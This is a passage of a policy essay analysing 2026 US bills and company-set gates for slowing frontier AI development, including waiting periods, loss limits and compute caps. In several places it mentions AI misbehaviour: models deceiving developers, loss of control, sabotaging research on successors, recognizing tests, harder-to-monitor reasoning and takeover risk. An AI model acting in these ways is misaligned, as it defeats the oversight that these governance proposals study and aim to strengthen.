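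In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bipartisan bill for a mandatory gate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone, called the bill "a great first step" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. But MIRI also wanted developers to disclose what they were building before training began and before they used a model internally, because otherwise the government would learn of a dangerous ability only when the company was ready to sell it.

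The next major proposal was broader but had a weaker gate. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it oversee private auditors called independent verification organizations. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* stressed that these auditors would examine models after training and that no agency could veto a release.

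A hundred million dollars would hire 200 evaluators at a cost of $500,000 a year each, which is well above the government's usual pay. But the money would also have to cover computing power, secure facilities and the supervision of auditors, and it is less than a tenth of what the FDA spends on drug review.

The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Charlie Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the suspension made it harmful overall.

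In response to some of the criticism, Obernolte and Trahan completed a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 22. It kept the audits and incident reports, added an emergency power, and limited preemption to transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* still described it as "a visibility bill at heart", though one backed by a serious threat of government action.

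The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 53 uses similar thresholds. The federal definition covers developing and storing a model as well as deploying it, so a company could not avoid the law by keeping its model in-house.

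Few real incidents reach that level, so the bill defined reportable incidents more broadly, to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that shows an increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would presumably have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control, even though nobody died.

The bill would have been difficult to carry out. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Federal agencies often need more than a year for one set. Yet *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the bill created this official in a single line of its definitions. Stern's findings on medical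 devices suggest that if the rules came late or were vague, the first companies audited would have to guess what was required, and small companies would have the most trouble affording the delay.

Six representatives sponsored the July bill, three from each party. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as still pending there in September.

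By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarized a Reuters report, the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they still wanted to override state laws.

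On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate with three minimum demands. They wanted binding standards written by the government; mandatory independent evaluations and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment; and freedom for states to go further. The July FRONTIER Act partly met the second demand but not the third, because it overrode state laws on three subjects.

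### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. In several respects Anthropic asked for weaker rules than Obernolte and Trahan had. Many people had expected it to ask for stronger ones, since Amodei had become the industry's most prominent advocate of pacing.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies three main faults in the bill. First, it would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices, but the evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price", and the Gujarat experiment supports his prediction.

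The second fault concerned the power to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it. The judge would still hear about that harm, because the department would have to prove it, but the listed factors all favor the developer.

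The government bears nearly all the burden of proof under this arrangement. The department would probably lose if it relied on a finding as inconclusive as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement about Astra in August.

The third fault was preemption. The draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, much as the July FRONTIER Act would, but it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder than under existing law. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. Only Congress could tighten the rules, which is a strange choice for a company whose co-founder thinks full recursive self-improvement may arrive in 2027.

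Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research were better than FRONTIER's. There is also a reasonable case for involving a court, because the administration had singled Anthropic out for hostile treatment and Anthropic had grounds to fear that officials would use a veto to punish it. Zvi Mowshowitz's explanation was that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

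The Senate negotiators found a better way to guard against abuse. Their version lets the government block a model first, and the company then goes to court. Both versions let a judge overrule officials, but they differ in what happens while the judge is deciding. If a developer can release its model during the case and publishes the weights, a later government victory will be worthless, whereas a block that the judge overturns delays the release by some weeks. A law could limit that delay by making the block expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it.

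Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. In November Amodei published his own principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The October draft looks bad by the tests suggested by Carpenter and Moss's account of capture, because it moved the rules toward the company's interest, as the company intended. But it was only a proposal, and other people's objections quickly weakened it.

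### The three bills

Within two months of the leak, Congress had three stronger bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19, then released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal partner.

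All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The table compares the bills with the earlier proposals.

| Proposal in 2026 | Who tests | Government's power over a release | Stricter state laws |
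|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Private auditors | None | Suspended for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors with a federal license | Emergency power | Overridden on three subjects |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | Must persuade a court | Overridden for frontier AI |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Can block a dangerous model | Stay in force |
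| MONITOR Act, December | Independent organizations | No release without approval | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Stay in force |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would let the government intervene against a dangerous model but would set no binding federal standard for models to meet. A developer could release an ordinary model on schedule unless officials acted to stop it, so most of the burden of proof would fall on the government.

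MONITOR would require approval for advanced models, as drug regulation does for drugs, so a model would stay off the market if the evidence about it was unclear. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, and he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress needed to require such monitoring at every company. Under his bill, independent organizations would test the models and the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve them. As with Boeing, much would depend on whether the department could see the evidence the testers had seen.

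SAFE has the widest reach. Government employees working inside AI companies would test models before the companies deployed them internally or externally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy said the purpose was to make companies "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which puts much of the burden of proof on the developer. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

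Permanent evaluators could see things that visiting ones miss, such as a company's private rehearsals for a test. With a legal right to be there, they would not have to worry, as METR did, that they might lose access if they were critical.

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would strengthen product liability, which Sacks had warned an approval process would replace. A developer in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face attack could owe compensation whatever its evaluators had concluded beforehand. Liability gives companies that can pay compensation a reason to look for dangers that the official tests leave out.

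All three bills would have someone other than the developer evaluate models. They would also leave states free to go further, as the advocacy groups had asked in September. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of the groups' demand for binding federal standards.

### What would slow development

The accord and the voluntary reviews would barely slow progress, because a company can satisfy both while building its next generation of models at full speed. They take up some staff time, and a worried board might occasionally hold back a model.

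The FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect in ordinary times. Its main benefit would be the information from audits and incident reports, which would help officials recognize an emergency. Any slowdown would then depend on how willing they were to use their power to block.

Like any release gate, MONITOR would mainly change when models are released. It could also slow development if the approval standard rose with each generation and required more safety work, but it would slow development little if companies learned to pass a fixed standard easily.

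SAFE's tests before internal deployment could slow development itself, because a company could not use a new model to build its successor until the tests were finished. The delay might be short, since evaluators working inside the company could start testing unfinished versions during training and, if they found nothing alarming, might need only a few more days at the end. A good gate should delay a safe model by a week and a dangerous one by months, but it would not slow a race between companies whose models all pass.

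Most important for pacing, SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. Anton Leicht had argued that lasting pacing would need safety gates, speed limits and input limits, and SAFE would authorize all three.

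If CAISI told Anthropic to return to its rate of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025, the effect would depend on how much the company has sped up since then. METR's central estimate is that it now improves its models about twice as fast, so gains that currently take a year would take about two. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores put the current rate at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, so the limit could cut the company's pace by as little as 9% or as much as 66%. Anthropic and CAISI could argue for months about whether the company was over the limit.

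A limit on inputs would be easier to define. CAISI could adopt Larsen and Dean's cap, which limits capability research to 15% of computing power. Somebody would still have to decide which experiments count as capability research and which as safety research, and companies would have a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. A government evaluator with a legal right to the records could insist on the kind of check that Anthropic dropped from METR's work.

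Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office presents the bill as a response to the July letter on pacing. The bill would not slow AI development by itself, but a limit on pace would require such measurements, and CAISI could start developing them before there is agreement on a limit.

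SAFE would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. This would constrain companies little today, because METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but it would constrain them more as AI improved. Suppose people must do work that takes up a fifth of a research project's current time, and AI does the rest ten times as fast as now. The project then takes 28% of its current time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the AI became, research could go no more than five times as fast as it does now.

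The rule would therefore restrain development most when AI was most capable, as a development gate would. Its weakness is the word "meaningful", because a company could employ people to approve thousands of decisions a day without understanding them, and the human share of the work would shrink to almost nothing. CAISI would have to specify which decisions people make and what they must know before making them.

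SAFE would not require CAISI to use any of these powers, including the power to limit growth, and CAISI belongs to an administration whose president has rejected slowing down. The bill would also bind American companies much more firmly than foreign ones. If Lifland and colleagues are right that slowing down within the United States alone could gain at most about a year, such a limit would be most useful as preparation for an international agreement.

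Hashim and colleagues think SAFE's biggest problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. A company that releases a model every four months would release four more in that time. In the scenario Gan used, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

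Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI has to write standards and hire evaluators. The July FRONTIER Act allows too little time, demanding everything within 180 days from an office that hardly exists. But the parts don't all have to start at once. Evaluators could move into the companies within months and begin measuring, because observing a company requires less preparation than judging its models. A simple limit on inputs could also start early, and CAISI could replace it with something better once it had reliable tests.

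The bills' prospects are uncertain. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump has resisted new safety rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. SAFE has only one Republican sponsor, while the weaker FRONTIER Act had three in July. SAFE's sponsors are still asking experts and the relevant committees for changes, so the limits on growth may be dropped from the final text.

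## Gates that AI companies set for themselves

Until Congress passes one of these bills, only the gates a developer sets for itself can reliably hold back an American frontier model. A company can set up such a gate within weeks and improve it as it learns, but it can also remove it when a rival catches up.

### A promise to stop, and its revision

Anthropic published the best-known voluntary gate, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities as it made them larger. If a model reached a level whose safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models, or hold back the release, until they were. As written, this was a development gate, although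 Anthropic set the levels, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to stop. Its reason was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer study the most advanced models. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It now publishes regular risk reports and safety goals, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

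The argument is coherent and fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a minimum safety standard that applies to only one team mostly helps the others win. But a company that will stop only when it is ahead can nearly always find a reason to continue. As Parekh notes, Amodei himself observes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic still held models back after the revision. It limited Claude Mythos Preview to cyber defenders in April 2026, then released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. The two models had the same pretraining loss, 0.250, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. So the public got a model with an equally strong base after about two months. The restriction applied to customers but not to Anthropic's own researchers, so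 it gated release without restricting development.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced measures that affect development. Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if its security was not good enough by January (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026).

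Anthropic is using the delay of its next model to move more than 100 people to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Staff have already found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in the company's own systems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Amodei calls all these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

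How much a 14-day wait slows a company depends on how much the new model would have helped. Research doesn't stop during the wait, because staff can use the previous model. Suppose a generation takes 120 days when researchers have the newest model from the start, and that this model makes research g times as fast as its predecessor did. With a wait of W days, a generation then takes

120 + W(1 − 1/g) days.

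The table shows the resulting slowdown for Anthropic's 14 days and for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law. The last column shows the maximum slowdown, which assumes that research would stop completely without the new model.

| Wait | New model speeds research by a fifth | New model doubles research speed | No research without the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% slower | 6% slower | 10% slower |
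| 60 days | 8% slower | 20% slower | 33% slower |
| 90 days | 11% slower | 27% slower | 43% slower |

The first column is probably closest to the present. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of improvement. That gain built up over several generations of models, so a single new model presumably adds much less. Anthropic would then lose two or three days per generation by waiting.

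The effect would grow if AI took over more of the work. If a generation took only 30 days and nothing could proceed without the newest model, a 14-day wait would cut the pace by about a third and a 90-day wait by three-quarters. Amodei says he wants to prevent that kind of runaway acceleration.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that a company needs six more generations to reach an AI it can no longer control. Six waits would then postpone that point by 84 days. This estimate is generous to Anthropic because it leaves out any progress made during the waits. If research continues during them and each model speeds it up by only a fifth, the total delay is 14 days.

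The pretraining delay is a bigger setback. Six weeks is over a third of a four-month generation, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race this close. On Anthropic's capability index, its best internal model scored 175.8 in August and 186.3 in November, a gain of about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, six weeks of progress is nearly five points, about the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But the delay happens only once, so it moves the schedule back without changing the rate of progress. Researchers can also keep improving their methods and post-training existing models during the delay, so Anthropic will probably recover some of the lost time.

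The pause in public releases slows development the least, because a company can still use unreleased models internally. Anthropic already does this with the November model, which scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

Reuters took the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the longer one Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Häggström objects that Amodei wants the longer wait only if competitors must observe it too. The formula suggests that Anthropic could wait longer without being overtaken, at least for now. If each new model speeds research by a fifth, a 60-day wait adds ten days to a generation. A company with a three-month lead could then observe the wait alone for nine generations, or about three years, before a rival caught up. If each model doubled the speed of research, the lead would last only three generations.

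Investors did not seem alarmed by the measures. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors would accept if a rival took the lead. The article also describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies.

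Companies can easily get around a waiting period if the rules are loose. Anthropic's waiting period starts when training ends, but companies save working copies of a model throughout training. A company could use one of these copies before the wait begins, and it may already be better than the last finished model. A company could also use the new model to write training data during the wait and describe the work as safety research, which Anthropic's rule exempts. A law would need to cover unfinished copies and anything the new model produces, and evaluators would need to see which model did which work.

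### What Amodei would put into law

The 60 to 90 days are part of a framework for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarizes its five principles:

- A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders test models and can block both releases and internal training.
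- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A waiting period keeps a significantly more capable model from improving its successors.
- Companies may not train or deploy models above set levels of capability until they have made matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period starts at 60 to 90 days, but an agency could lengthen it substantially. The fifth principle is a development gate whose standard rises with capability, the kind of gate most likely to slow progress. Like the SAFE AI Act, the principles combine tests before internal use with limits on growth.

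They are also far stricter than the bill Anthropic circulated in October. Amodei now wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have complied with every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but is more skeptical of the theory behind Anthropic's voluntary steps, which is that responsible practices help a company recruit talented people and that competitors then copy the practices to keep up. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

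Amodei offers some evidence from hiring that companies copy each other's safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to join his, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He also admits that the approach works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Copying is more plausible when a practice requires little sacrifice. A rival might hire evaluators to attract staff, but it gains little by matching a competitor's six-week delay that has just helped it catch up.

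### Limits based on training loss

On November 22, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a series of limits on pretraining loss, which would be a different kind of gate. A company would have to reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring its models before crossing each limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write down before they answer.

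Loss has several advantages for this purpose. Tests of particular skills become too easy within months, whereas the same loss scale has lasted for years. A company can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and so before the model is at its most dangerous. Lower loss has also tended to come before new abilities, even ones nobody was testing for.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German summary, reports the losses that OpenAI measured on its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. A recent model, at about 0.76, solved long-open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further field-changing abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

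OpenAI could reach that range within months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the company's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732. At the recent rate, it would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, before April 2027. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half. A limit at 0.70 would therefore stop OpenAI very soon, unless researchers found a better way to monitor models by February. Pachocki himself doubts that alignment and monitoring can advance as quickly as capability.

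He also acknowledges that nobody knows how low loss can go. Close to that floor, a small improvement might represent a large jump in ability, so limits at equal intervals would allow bigger and bigger steps in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that companies use different data and divide text into units differently, so their scores are hard to compare. An outside evaluator could partly solve this by testing every model on the same secret text and counting loss per character, though companies with different kinds of training data would still argue over which text was fair.

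### Kaplan's three objections

Two weeks after Pachocki's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures. He welcomed the proposal and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit.

The table lists loss alongside scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities, as evidence for his first objection, that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

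| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If OpenAI had adopted a limit of 0.89, it would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released the more capable o3. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss although they appeared almost three years apart, so such a limit would also have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them.

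Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. It could change how it ends the pretraining run, train partly toward a different goal, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished product might be just as good, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its score on an index of the finished model's abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor would be more likely to catch a lie than one of these changes.

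This is a strong point about loss, but Kaplan's alternative has a similar weakness. The models that matter most for pacing are the ones that only a company's staff use. If such a model scored low because the company tested it with poor instructions or too little time, no customer would notice. An embedded evaluator who could run the tests personally would make such weak testing much harder.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of artificial environments that reward success at tasks. If an environment rewards the wrong behavior, heavy training strengthens that behavior. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

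Kaplan also compared four models that went through this later training at about the same time. On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Four models from one company are too few to settle the question, and Kaplan treats the result as preliminary, in part because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests.

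OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. It has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the models used as monitors. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, and this may differ between models. A limit on both stages of training would avoid having to guess which effect is larger.

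Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside the measures Anthropic prefers: the capabilities of finished models, evasion of monitoring and AI's contribution to AI research. Combining several measures makes gaming harder, but it also gives companies more to dispute. Anthropic's comparison of its models with OpenAI's is already open to question because it tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings. Someone other than the companies would have to choose the measures and decide what happens when their results conflict.

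### Older models or fewer chips

The AI Futures Project has published two proposals for slowing research that don't require measuring how capable a model is. Lifland and colleagues would make a company wait nine months before using a model for AI research, and Larsen and Dean would cap the computing power used for capability research.

Nine months is much longer than any wait Amodei has suggested. With four-month generations, a company would do all its research with models at least one generation out of date. If each generation speeds research by a fifth, the calculation behind the earlier table gives a new model every 5.4 months, about 26% slower than without the rule. If each generation doubles the speed, a new model takes more than eight months, and the pace falls by half.

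Lifland and colleagues also see a safety benefit apart from the time gained. An AI that does research on its successor could sabotage the work or train the successor to share its own goals. The nine-month rule would give people that long to study a model before it had the chance to do either. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that auditors would need to determine which uses of a model count as AI research, which is difficult when the same coding assistant writes both billing software and training programs.

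The cap on computing power limits the share that a company can spend on capability research. Larsen and Dean would first have each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 19% on serving customers. To meet a 15% cap, it would have to cut its research computing by about three-quarters. It could sell the freed capacity to customers, so it would lose less revenue than it would from a pause in releases.

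They count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety research, but it would also restrict safety research that makes models more useful. Their estimate of a year's delay assumes a start in January 2027, which is unrealistic for a scheme that needs logs, auditors and definitions. They wrote the proposal quickly, have little confidence in the details, and think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to prepare a more durable international regime.

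Kaplan's disclosures make a cap on total research computing look better than a limit on the size of single training runs. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York law. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A cap on the total would cover all of these uses.

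Lifland and colleagues recommend against combining their nine-month rule with their similar limits on computing power. Publishing the logs would be a sensible first step toward either rule, because an evaluator can't enforce one without knowing what the chips are doing. The logs would also let rivals confirm that a company is slowing down when it claims to be.

### When rivals agree to slow down

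A company that slows down on its own breaks no law. But American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to produce less.

Four subscribers to AI services made this argument in a lawsuit filed six days after Amodei's September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on behalf of paying customers across the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies made an illegal deal when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. The suit also cites the July letter on pacing. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

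Public approval of an essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, and the July letter mostly asked for government help, a kind of request that antitrust law generally protects. An actual agreement on pace would carry more legal risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could still defend shared safety tests as a benefit to customers, but "racing is too risky" is close to the argument the Court rejected. A company that loses an antitrust case owes its victims three times their losses.

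Antitrust law creates a particular problem for conditional promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can last if each firm expects the other to hold back too. A firm would naturally create that expectation by saying "we will wait 60 days if you do", but to an antitrust lawyer that sounds like an offer, and a rival's public yes sounds like acceptance. Pachocki's version carries less antitrust risk because each company would adopt the limits individually, but a court could still infer an agreement if all of them chose the same number in the same week.

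Developers would find it hard to agree even without the legal risk. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expresses doubt that all the frontier developers could settle on one.

The government could support pacing agreements in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies in writing that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, which is quick but would not stop private customers from suing. Congress could exempt the agreements from antitrust law. AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, but the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of corporate power are also suspicious, and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the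 AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to organize safety talks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's essay collection *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether such cooperation needs special protection or whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety work from collusion.

The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that can legally discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices or which customers to serve. A narrow exemption would reduce this danger. It could cover only published limits and safety measurements, require a government official at every meeting, and expire after a year or two.

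A legal limit would remove most of the problem. If an agency ordered every frontier company to wait 60 days, or set bounds on growth as the SAFE AI Act would allow, each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals. The agency would choose the pace, so the leaders would have less chance to set it to suit themselves. Amodei asked in September only that the government mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, which Congress could do sooner. Such talks would still let the companies decide how much to slow down, and each could leave the arrangement when it fell behind.
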